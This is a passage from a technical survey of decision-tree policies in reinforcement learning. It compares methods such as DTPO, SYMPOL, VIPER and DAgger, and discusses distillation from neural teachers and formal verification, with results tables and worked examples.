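In the worked example, the feature values are 2 and 3, the weights are 2 and 1, and the threshold is 1. The test keeps only the first feature, which has the larger weight, and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The smooth curve turns 3 into 0.95, which the tree rounds to 1, sending the state down the "true" branch. Because of this rounding, the rewards during training come from the same tree that people will read. The update uses the slope of the smooth curve, so the weights can keep changing, and if the second weight overtakes the first, the test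 switches features.

These trees also produce continuous actions, such as the exact thrust of an engine. Each leaf can hold fixed numbers or a linear formula over some or all of the features. The results for Lunar Lander, averaged over five seeds, show how much depends on the leaves:

| Policy | Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 8 | 226.4 |
| The same kind of tree, made crisp after training | 8 | −451.6 |
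| Crisp during training, fixed action in each leaf | 32 | 192.4 |
| Crisp during training, one feature per formula | 8 | 190.1 |
| Crisp during training, two features per formula | 8 | 258.4 |
| Crisp during training, all features in each formula | 8 | 300.5 |
| Neural network with 68,610 parameters | – | 298.5 |

Training the crisp tree directly removed most of the performance loss from conversion. Matching the neural network also required formulas in the leaves. Each leaf in the best tree contains two formulas with nine numbers each, one for the main engine and one for the side thrusters. The tests are as readable as in any other tree, but much of the control happens in the formulas, which is why Vos and Verwer object to these trees.

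### Refitting the tree to improved targets

Vos and Verwer's DTPO does not need a gradient for the tests. It uses an idea from gradient boosting, which builds a large collection of trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. DTPO also fits a new tree in every round, but the new tree replaces the old one, so there is only one tree to read.

In each update cycle, the current tree controls the agent for 10,000 steps, and the critic estimates the advantage of each action taken. For every visited state, DTPO looks up the action probabilities in the current leaf and calculates how they should change to make better-than-expected actions more likely. The adjusted probabilities become that state's target. A standard regression-tree program then builds a new tree from scratch to predict the targets from the features. DTPO keeps the new tree only if it improves the objective on the same 10,000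 steps. Finally, DTPO trains the critic on the new experience.

Suppose the tree is a single leaf that pushes a cart left or right with equal probability, under a pole that may lean either way. Pushing towards the lean has an advantage of 1, and pushing away from it has an advantage of −1. With a learning rate of 1, and the gradient taken separately for each step, the target probability of pushing right becomes 0.73 in states where the pole leans right and 0.27 where it leans left. A single leaf could only predict the average, 0.5, which would leave the policy unchanged. One test on the pole's angle reproduces all the targets, so the regression program picks it. In the next cycle, the two probabilities move further apart.

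Greedy tree-growing chooses the tests, but none is permanent, unlike those in *Conservative Q-Improvement* and Policy Tree. However, the method needs large batches, because each new tree contains only information from the latest batch, whereas a neural network's weights retain what it learned from earlier data. Vos and Verwer found batches of 10,000 steps enough for most tasks and 50,000 better for complex ones.

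DTPO repeats the cycle up to 1,500 times, or about 15 million steps. Every ten cycles it tests a copy of the tree with each leaf rounded to a single action, and at the end it returns the best of these copies. Rounding could lose reward, as it does with soft trees, but DTPO compares the trees by their performance after rounding.

### Seventeen environments with 16 leaves

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER in 17 environments, with at most 16 leaves per tree. They also ran the neural counterpart of each method. DTPO's counterpart was PPO with a neural policy, and VIPER's was its teacher, a neural network trained with Q-learning (a deep Q-network, or DQN). They trained each method with three random seeds and measured the average return over 1,000 episodes.

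VIPER had the higher average in ten environments and DTPO in seven. The pattern is clearer when each tree stands beside its neural counterpart:

| Environment | DTPO | Neural PPO | VIPER | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation3D | 49.30 | 53.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TigerVsAntelope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| CartPole | 493.75 | 492.62 | 367.10 | 305.57 |
| Frozenlake 12×12 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
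| Frozenlake 8×8 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Pendulum with two actions | −628.49 | −149.29 | −207.49 | −153.76 |
| Xor | 1000.00 | 487.92 | 996.65 | 996.69 |

In Navigation3D, the agent crosses a three-dimensional grid in which each cell has its own chance of making the agent disappear. The DQN never learned to cross it, so VIPER had no useful policy to copy, while DTPO nearly matched the PPO network. In Frozenlake, the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. On the largest map, the PPO network almost never reached the goal and DTPO rarely did, whereas the DQN and VIPER succeeded more than 60% of the time. In 11 of the 17 environments, the better tree method was the one with the better neural counterpart.

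The learning method doesn't explain all the results. On the 8×8 map the PPO network succeeded 82% of the time, nearly as often as the DQN, yet DTPO reached only 42%. In Pendulum, which rewards holding an arm upright, the PPO network had the best score and DTPO had by far the worst. The 16-leaf limit can't be the reason in either case, because VIPER found good trees under the same limit. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that DTPO can get stuck in local optima, as policy gradient methods often do.

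Three seeds are also few for such variable results. VIPER's CartPole average of 367 has a standard error of 121, so its lower score there is weak evidence that it performs worse. Both approaches used roughly 15 million steps of experience. DTPO usually finished in under two hours, while VIPER took seven or eight, mostly to train the DQN. Vos and Verwer expect better integration with fast simulators to shorten that time considerably.

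They also varied the number of leaves, using six seeds and taking the best result for each size. Four leaves were enough for nearly optimal play in CartPole, eight in Frozenlake 4×4 and 16 in Pendulum. A harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up, needed at least 64 leaves.

### Reading the CartPole tree

The four-leaf CartPole tree uses the pole's angle and the direction in which it is turning. Read aloud, it has four rules:

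- If the pole leans left and is turning left, push the cart left.
- If it leans right and is turning right, push right.
- If it leans left but is turning right, push left.
- If it leans right but is turning left, push right.

Pushing the cart towards the lean moves the base back under the pole. In the last two cases the pole is already on its way back, and the push speeds up its return.

All four rules amount to pushing towards the side the pole leans to, which a single test on the angle could express. The test on turning can matter only because the two halves of the tree switch between "left" and "right" at slightly different angles. This difference probably steadies the pole, since a rule based on the angle alone would keep pushing until the pole had swung past upright and then do the same on the other side. Vos and Verwer describe the two halves as almost equal and interpret them together.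 This makes the tree easy to explain but omits the difference in thresholds, so a summary in words can lose information even when the tree has only four leaves.

The tree for the swing-up task has 29 nodes. Its first tests divide the track into a left, a middle and a right region. Near either edge, the agent moves the cart back towards the centre unless the pole is about to fall outwards. The rules for the two edge regions mirror each other, although training did not require this. For brevity, Vos and Verwer do not explain the middle region, where the agent does most of the balancing. They also say that the tree may be too large to interpret completely.

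### SYMPOL

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) returns to the straight-through trick for trees with plain actions in their leaves. The method, SYMPOL, was presented at ICLR in 2025. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives two reasons for training trees this way. Gradient descent adjusts all the tests together, and the tree can replace a neural network in existing training programs.

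Each test in SYMPOL keeps a weight and a separate threshold for every feature. When the agent acts, the test uses only the feature with the largest weight and rounds its answer to yes or no. The gradient passes through both discrete steps as if they weren't there. A neural critic estimates the state values, and PPO uses these estimates to update the tree.

Trees are less stable to train than networks, because changing a test near the root can send many states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on. The amount doubles in stages up to 128 times its starting value, and the gradient batches grow at the same rate. Small batches early on allow quick, varied changes, and large ones later keep noise from spoiling a good tree. The researchers also pull the feature weights mildly towards zero, which keeps the weights close together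 so that a test can still switch to another feature. Performance dropped when they removed any of these parts.

SYMPOL was tested on five control tasks with five training runs each. It was compared with soft trees converted after training and with trees fitted to copy a neural network's actions.

| Task | SYMPOL | Soft tree made crisp | Copied tree, depth 8 | Soft tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
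| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −205 | −75 | −77 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −221 | −150 | −124 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | −10 | 96 | −4 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1343 | −854 | −310 | −191 |

Marton and colleagues measured how much reward was lost in conversion by comparing the reward of the model they trained with that of the tree they ended up using. They expressed the difference as Cohen's D, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the results. A value above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The average Cohen's D was 3.13 for soft trees made crisp, 2.53 for copied trees of depth 8, 3.45 for copied trees of depth 5 and −0.019 for SYMPOL.

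SYMPOL's figure should be close to zero, because the trained model and the final tree are the same. The average also hides some variation, because in MountainCar the final tree happened to score better than in validation (D = −1.04), which offsets smaller losses elsewhere. More importantly, the measure shows only whether a tree matches the model it came from. Direct optimisation guarantees that people read the policy that learned the task, but that policy may still perform poorly. In LunarLander, SYMPOL lost little between training and use, but it scored −57, nearly 300 points below the neural network's 241.

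Marton and colleagues suggest that single-feature tests suit worlds made of distinct objects better than physical ones. Whether a lander should fire an engine depends on its height, speed and tilt together, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps. Their results in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with walls, doors and lava, fit this explanation. SYMPOL scored 0.953 on one lava task, against 0.760 for the neural network, and came close to the network on the other four. But the explanation can't be complete, because the soft tree used slanted tests in LunarLander and still scored −124.

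SYMPOL's trees are moderately small. Marton and colleagues trained them at depth 7, which allows 255 nodes, and then removed tests whose answer was already certain. This left an average of 50.5 nodes, about 25 of which were tests. The MountainCar trees were the smallest, and the main rule of one is simply to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. The CartPole trees averaged 39.4 nodes, although Vos and Verwer needed only seven for the same task. One had 59 nodes, many of them testing the cart's position, which isn't necessary for a perfect score. SYMPOL doesn't penalise size, so unnecessary tests can stay in the tree and make it slower to read.

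### A wall-follower in DistShift

Marton and colleagues also give an example of what people can learn by reading a tree. In DistShift, a MiniGrid world, an agent has to walk around lava to reach a goal. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. SYMPOL solved the task consistently.

Each test in the tree checks whether a certain object is at a certain position in the small area the agent can see. Marton and colleagues read the tests and found that the agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space to its left, which made it follow the wall. It hadn't learned to get around lava or look for the goal. Following the wall led to the goal only because of where the goal happened to be.

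This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns useful skills but applies them to a goal its designers didn't intend. The problem was visible in the tree but not in the reward, and Marton and colleagues could use the tree to make a prediction and test it. When they moved the goal and the lava to random positions, the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with random positions from the start. This tree included tests for the goal, and the agent solved the randomised worlds.

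Neural networks trained in the original world failed in the same way. To notice this in the networks, someone would have had to think of moving the goal, whereas researchers could see the problem in the tree before any such test. The example favours the method because the designers of DistShift built it to expose this kind of failure and the researchers who read the tree knew the world well.

### Exact gradients and better starting points

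*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) suggests that the straight-through trick accounts for part of the LunarLander gap. The trick calculates gradients for a different function from the one the tree computes. In trees with a formula in each leaf, the trick causes two problems. Every leaf's output influences every test, even if the leaf is far from the one the state reached. The trick also trains only the leaf that the state reached, so the others remain poor alternatives and the tree keeps sending states where it sent them before. On one prediction task, a tree trained this way regularly used eight leaves, compared with 20 for the paper's alternative.

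A hard tree that chooses among discrete actions can be written exactly as a neural network. Each test computes a weighted sum of the features, and the sign of the sum decides the branch. To score a leaf, the network adds up the absolute values of all these sums, then subtracts the absolute value of each sum whose sign leads away from that leaf. It subtracts nothing for the leaf that the state reaches, so that leaf always has the highest score. For example, if a tree's only test gives 3, the "true" leaf scores 3 and the "false" leaf scores 0. The scores change smoothly with the weights, so every test has a useful gradient.

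With 32 leaves, a tree trained like this scored 252.5 in LunarLander with discrete actions, against 245 for a neural network of similar size. An oblique tree trained with straight-through gradients scored 183.6, so the exact gradient added about 69 points. Continuous control trees, which use single-feature tests and straight-through gradients, scored −85. The gap between the oblique and single-feature trees trained with straight-through gradients was therefore larger, at about 269 points. This supports Marton and colleagues' explanation, but the best result comes from a less readable tree, because every test can weigh all eight features.

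In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) train trees that output the next ten actions at once, so that a user can see a short plan as well as the current move. They add and remove leaves during training to keep the trees compact. Training such trees from scratch proved difficult. In a Lunar Lander task with added wind and noise, one version averaged 160.8, compared with 247.5 for a tree that output one action at a time.

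Trees did better when they were first fitted to copy a neural network and then optimised for return. In the windy task, the planning tree scored 129.4 as a copy and 258.4 after optimisation, while a modestly sized neural network that planned in the same way scored 270. Trees without plans improved from 125.1 to 258.7, but they ended up with more than twice as many parameters as the trees trained from scratch. All these trees have linear formulas in their leaves, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

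## The case for copying a trained neural network

In the experiments by Hirota and colleagues, copying a network only gave the tree a better starting point, but copying can also produce the finished policy. Neural networks are good at finding policies by trial and error, which is difficult for trees because they use hard tests. However, programs such as CART routinely fit trees to labelled examples. The designer therefore trains a network as the teacher and fits a tree, the student, to the teacher's actions.

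*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023) points out that the method works with any kind of teacher because it needs only pairs of states and actions. The designer can also query the network on any state as often as necessary, which would be impractical with a human expert.

Copying a trained network into a tree rests on the assumption that a tree can represent a good policy even if it is hard to train one directly. Bastani and colleagues take this idea from earlier research on compressing networks, which concluded that deep networks outperform simpler models mainly because they are easier to train. Their own comparison supports it. In cart-pole, VIPER's tree earned the maximum reward of 200, while a form of fitted Q iteration with a tree policy reached only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes. VIPER's episode count included the episodes used to train the teacher.

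*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar gap. A continuous U-Tree that learned cart-pole from reward scored 20.9, while a related tree that copied a network scored 147.9. The second tree also had linear formulas in its leaves, so copying may not account for the whole difference.

Copying a network into a tree also has some theoretical support. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that an algorithm can efficiently extract a tree from a network if weighted sums of the network's internal activations give the intermediate results that the tree needs. The proof covers prediction from fixed data, whereas an agent's mistakes change the states it sees next.

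### Mistakes that compound

The simplest way to copy a teacher is to record it for many episodes and fit a tree to the recordings. The tree may match nearly all the recorded actions and still fail when it acts on its own. A good teacher keeps the pole almost upright, so the recordings contain few states in which the pole leans far over. One small mistake by the tree can tip the pole further than the teacher ever let it lean. The tree was fitted without examples of such states, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

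*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than its teacher a student can perform. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the student errs with probability ε in the states the teacher visits. The student's total penalty can then exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the student has T chances to leave the teacher's path, and each departure can affect up to T later steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra penalty can be as high as 10, compared with at most 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

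More recordings of the same kind don't solve this. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human driver. The kart kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The student sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because no recording showed what to do there.

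Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples in the states that the student reaches. The first round works as before. In every later round, the current student acts, and the teacher labels each state the student visits with the action it would have taken there. DAgger adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole collection. At the end, it keeps the student that did best in validation. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

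The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the states the student visits, and u is the most reward that can be lost through a single wrong action if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total reward lost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can end the episode, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than T²ε. The proof also requires a convex training objective, which trees don't have, so DAgger is a heuristic when the student is a tree.

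*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* compares the two ways of collecting examples for trees. The "recorded" columns use 30,000 examples from the teacher's episodes. The "iterative" columns also use 30,000, but a third of them come from states that earlier trees reached. Each entry is the smallest depth, up to 10, at which a tree solved the task.

| Task | One feature per test, recorded | One feature per test, iterative | Oblique tests, recorded | Oblique tests, iterative |
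|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| CartPole swing-up | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 | 7 |
| LunarLander | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 | 2 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | over 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Examples from the student's states helped the oblique trees in five of the seven tasks, but they helped the more readable single-feature trees only in Pendulum. Pendulum's recordings also covered the narrowest range of states, because a good teacher swings the arm up quickly and then holds it in nearly the same position for the rest of the episode. The oblique results are somewhat optimistic, since each is from the best of ten trees grown from different random starts. The iterative method also took about ten times as long.

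A third method in the same experiments had the teacher label random states from a box around the ones it had visited. This method solved LunarLander at depth 2 but failed in Acrobot at every depth. In MountainCar, the random states included some that no agent ever reaches. The teacher's actions in those states were arbitrary, and the tree used tests to reproduce them.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

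DAgger counts all disagreements with the teacher equally. Bastani and colleagues show why this is a problem with the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is behind a side exit near the left end, and the right end has a slightly smaller one. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher at every step except at the exit, which it misses, so it gets no reward. Always going right gets nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. The second policy is therefore better for a small tree that can't copy the teacher exactly, but counting disagreements favours the first.

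A better measure of a mistake is how much value it loses. If the student takes action a in state s, the loss is V(s) − Q(s, a), where both values assume that the teacher acts from then on. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over the states the student visits equals the difference in return between teacher and student.

Standard tree-growing programs fit labels and can't use a loss that depends on which wrong action the tree picks. VIPER therefore assumes the worst and gives each state a single weight:

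weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

If a state has two actions worth 10 and 9.9, its weight is 0.1, because a mistake there hardly matters. If they are worth 10 and −5, the weight is 15. The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the teacher for several episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Calculate the weight of every state in the collection.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
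4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
5. Let the tree act for several episodes, label the states it visits with the teacher's actions, and add them to the collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and finally return the tree that did best in validation.

In the example, the second state is 150 times as likely as the first to enter the training set at each draw. A test that classifies states like the second correctly therefore reduces CART's error far more than one that does so for states like the first. The weights affect only the sampling, so the tree-growing program needs no changes. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

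The single weight is a crude summary when there are more than two actions. Suppose one leaf covers two equally common states. In the first, actions A, B and C are worth 10, 9.9 and −5. In the second, they are worth −5, 9.9 and 10. The teacher chooses A in the first state and C in the second, and both states have a weight of 15. VIPER's leaf will hold either A or C, each of which loses 15 in one of the states, or 7.5 on average. Action B would lose only 0.1 in each, but VIPER can't select it because it never appears as a label. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) makes the general objection that VIPER only separates right actions from wrong ones. It proposes scoring every action by its advantage instead, which would select B.

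The corridor has the same problem. Trying to leave it where there is no exit ends the episode with no reward, so nearly every cell has an action that forfeits all reward. All these cells get the same weight, and always going left still looks better than always going right. The theorem about the corridor concerns the exact loss, which VIPER only approximates.

### Teachers without a Q-function

A deep Q-network supplies the action values directly, but a teacher trained with policy gradients has only action probabilities. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of the value:

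Q(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The weight is then the logarithm of the ratio of the highest action probability to the lowest. If the teacher picks two actions with equal probability, the weight is 0. If it picks one of them 99% of the time, the weight is about 4.6.

The substitute comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns extra reward for keeping its choices random. Such an agent strongly favors an action only where the choice matters, so its log-probabilities differ in the same way as its action values. This need not hold for a network trained with an ordinary policy gradient method, which can assign almost all the probability to an action that is only slightly better than the others. VIPER would then give that state an unjustifiably large weight.

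Some teachers output a single continuous action, such as an exact force, without probabilities. *ORCAID* (2026) presents a method for extracting rules from such teachers. Its comparisons include trees fitted with DAgger alone, a set-up it describes as a variant of VIPER without Q-values.

### Proving things about the trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check how they behave. A tree with constant leaves divides the states into boxes and takes one action in each, so a statement about its behaviour breaks down into linear inequalities, which existing software can check.

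| Task | Size of tree | Return | Property checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 out of 21 | how far a state can shift before the action changes | under 3 seconds per state |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | 250 out of 250 | the paddle never misses the ball | under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | 200 out of 200 | the pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
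| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 nodes, with formulas in the leaves | 200 out of 200 | the system settles back into balance | 3.9 seconds |

In Atari Pong, the teacher played from the screen image, while the tree used a short list of numbers, such as the positions and velocities of the ball and the paddle. A teacher can therefore use features that nobody could read, as long as the student has a readable description of the same state. A program checked the tree's robustness, which is the smallest change in the features that would change the tree's action. For each leaf with a different action, the program calculated the smallest change that would move the state into that leaf, and then took the smallest of these. At five randomly chosen states, robustness ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

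Robustness shows only that the tree is steady near those five states, not that it plays well. Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove more about Atari Pong because they had no exact model of the game. For comparison, they checked a neural network with Reluplex, a verification program from 2017. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The gap in verification time may be smaller today. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists several newer tools for networks, including α,β-CROWN, but notes that larger policies are harder to certify.

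Toy Pong has simple physics and a wall in place of the opponent, so a full proof was possible. The proof requires showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The ball would then keep returning, and the game would never end. The checking program, Z3, found a counterexample: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had this flaw despite earning a perfect score in 50 test games.

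The original network handled that starting position correctly, so copying had introduced the error. Bastani and colleagues found that they could repair it either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved that the paddle never misses. The same proof wasn't available for the network, so it may have other flaws that nobody has found.

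The cart-pole proofs depend on more approximations. The safety proof covers ten steps out of 200 and treats the physics as linear. Stability means that the system settles back to its target. Neither the network that Bastani and colleagues trained nor the tree copied from it was stable, because keeping the pole above a certain height earns full reward even if the pole never settles. They therefore copied a classical controller instead, and proved stability in a small region around the upright position. That region lies inside a single leaf, so the proof concerns only one linear formula.

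Bastani and colleagues also credit the weights with making the trees small enough to check quickly. To reach a perfect score in Atari Pong, plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER. To reach a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size performed about equally well on the original Atari version of Pong. It suggests several possible reasons for the difference: its teacher's Q-values may have been poor, its trees could use oblique tests, and it limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. The tenfold reduction in tree size may therefore be specific to one set-up.

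### Copying the action values themselves

The leaves of a VIPER tree hold only actions, but a tree can also copy the teacher's action values. Saulières separates value-copying trees from other trees used in place of a network, because they don't imitate the policy directly. The choice between value-based and policy-based trees therefore also arises when a teacher is available.

Liu and colleagues build one Linear Model U-tree for each action. The program records states and Q-values while the trained network plays, then uses gradient descent to fit the linear formulas in the leaves to the recorded Q-values. When gradient descent no longer improves a leaf enough, the program splits that leaf using the test that minimizes the variation in Q-values within the new leaves. A linear formula can fit a sloping value function that would take many leaves with constant values to approximate.

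They judged each tree by its fidelity (how accurately it copied the network's values) and by the return it earned. The two measures often ranked the trees differently. In Mountain Car, they fitted several kinds of tree to states recorded while the network was learning. M5, a standard method, had an average error of 0.18, against 0.47 for the Linear Model U-tree, but its return was worse, at −178.7 against −154.6. The recordings included many states from early training that a good player seldom reaches. M5 fitted all the states equally well, whereas the U-tree fitted recent states more closely, and those came from better play.

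Accurate values can also lead to bad actions for a second reason: a small error can change which action has the highest value. Suppose the teacher's values for two actions are 10 and 9.9. A tree that predicts 9.8 and 10 is off by at most 0.2 but picks the wrong action, while a tree that predicts 15 and 14 is off by more than 4 and picks the right one.

Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues ran into this problem in *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation* (2020). Trees they trained for accuracy alone had very small errors but earned low rewards. Their Q-BSP trees therefore optimise a score that combines the accuracy of the values with whether they rank the actions in the teacher's order. Each test is oblique but uses only two features, and each action again has its own tree. At every level, the program tries several random changes, which can include removing an earlier test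 and drawing a new one.

| Task and tree | Average error in values | Leaves | Tree's return | Its teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, Linear Model U-tree | 14.23 | 416 | 147.9 | 175.5 |
| Cart-pole, Q-BSP tree | 2.22 | 45 | 200.0 | 194.9 |
| Mountain Car, Linear Model U-tree | 0.475 | 453 | −149.9 | −126.4 |
| Mountain Car, Q-BSP tree | 0.461 | 68 | −141.7 | −130.3 |

The Q-BSP trees did better on every measure, but the comparison is imperfect. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues had no access to the earlier program and took its results from the 2018 paper, so the two kinds of tree copied different networks. The errors in particular aren't strictly comparable, because each is measured against a different network's values. The difference in size is large enough that it probably reflects a real advantage. In Mountain Car it can't come from more accurate values, since the errors are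 nearly the same.

Both methods collect states mainly while the teacher plays, without DAgger's step of letting the student act. This exposes them to the drift that Ross and colleagues described, although Liu and colleagues reduce it by mixing in random actions that become rarer over time.

Trees that copy values are also larger than trees that copy actions. VIPER needed two leaves for a perfect score in its version of cart-pole, while the Q-BSP trees had 45. To find out what an agent with a value-copying tree will do, a reader has to follow one path for every action and compare the values, but this also shows how close the alternatives were. Such trees can still be verified. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues used Z3 to prove that their cart-pole agent keeps the pole within 10 degrees of upright for eight steps, under the same kind of linear approximation that Bastani and colleagues used.

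### Several agents at once

When several agents act together, an error by one tree can make another tree's correct action useless. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to this case in two ways. The simpler one, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree separately while the other agents keep their neural networks. This suits a designer who needs only one readable agent.

MAVIPER grows the trees of a whole team together, one level at a time. Before adding a test, it predicts what each teammate's finished tree would do in every training state. It drops the states where too few trees would act correctly, because one agent's correct action helps little there. The weights also change to average over the other agents' possible actions.

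In one task, two defenders must cover two targets so that an opponent can't tell which is the real one. Both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on features of the real target, while each MAVIPER defender concentrated on a different target. MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of episodes and IVIPER's in 33%, using trees of depth 4 against a range of opponents. When a single agent switched to a MAVIPER tree of depth 6, its team kept at least 75% of its original performance in every task.

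### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VIPER as a standard comparison, and its results depend heavily on the task. *DiPRL* (2026), a paper on learning policies as short programs, reports that VIPER matched its teacher in CartPole and did well in Acrobot and MountainCar. VIPER scored 0.55 to its teacher's 0.97 in DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door, and 164 to 283 in LunarLander. These teachers were trained with PPO and have no Q-function, so VIPER presumably had to use log-probabilities instead, which may partly explain the lower scores.

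Ringer and Tokic allowed their distilled trees up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. In most tasks the trees performed about as well as the networks they copied, and in LunarLander the tree did much better. In HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where an agent controls the joints of a running or walking body, the trees earned far less than the networks. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably the cause. An older result by Bastani and colleagues fits this explanation. They copied a HalfCheetah network with a larger tree, which earned 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but with 9,757 nodes, or about 4,900 leaves, that tree is no easier to read than many networks.

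DAgger has also outperformed simple recording in newer work. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) copies networks into ordered lists of threshold rules, which are closely related to trees. In CartPole, a list of about 34 rules trained with DAgger scored 473, compared with the teacher's 490, and DAgger beat one-off copying at every level of detail. In a landing task, the return rose from −201 to 155 as the thresholds became finer, but stayed below the teacher's 221. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the fine control that a soft landing requires.

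Practical applications show a similar range. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tested trees with 3 to 31 tests. Given enough tests, trees that grew only where they needed more detail came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees with the same number of tests. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) copied a controller that reroutes power through a grid. Its 100-leaf tree matched the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and the two agreed within the top three choices in 99.9%. A random forest with more than 190,000 nodes matched the preferred action in only 63.3%, so a larger model isn't always a better copy. As in the corridor example, agreement is an incomplete measure, because the effect of the tree's mismatches in the other 21.7% of states depends on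 which states they are.

Some of the newer trees are meant for a computer to check and are too large for a person to understand. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses one tree per agent, with about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. CART fits them to 100,000 recorded examples, without DAgger's later rounds. If the networks still choose the actions, a proof about the trees applies to the networks only where the trees and networks agree. The same limit applies to *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which fits a tree with DAgger and has a language model use it to describe the original agent's behaviour.

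A tree can closely match a network's actions and still move the agent differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copied into a decision tree a network that balances a pendulum with smoothly varying forces and earns a perfect score of 1,000. The tree's forces were close to the network's on the same recorded states. But each leaf can apply only one fixed force, so when the tree controlled the pendulum, it switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions. On a real machine, this switching would wear out the motor.

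## Whether a small tree should fit values or actions

A tree with enough leaves can both represent action values accurately and pick the right actions. When a tree has only a few leaves, the tests that make its values accurate may differ from those that separate states that call for different actions, and the training method determines which tests the tree uses.

Suppose an agent spends a quarter of its time in each of four cells in a row, and a tree may split the row once. Take the action values as known:

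| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of going left | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of going right | 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The better action is left in cell 1 and right in the other three cells, and its value is always 1 higher than the other action's. Each leaf stores the average value of each action over its cells, and the agent takes the action with the higher average.

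| Where the tree splits | Total squared error | Actions chosen | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 201.5 | right everywhere | 5.75 |
| Between cells 1 and 2 | 133.3 | left, then right | 6.00 |
| Between cells 2 and 3 | 1.0 | a tie, then right | 5.75 |
| Between cells 3 and 4 | 134.7 | right everywhere | 5.75 |

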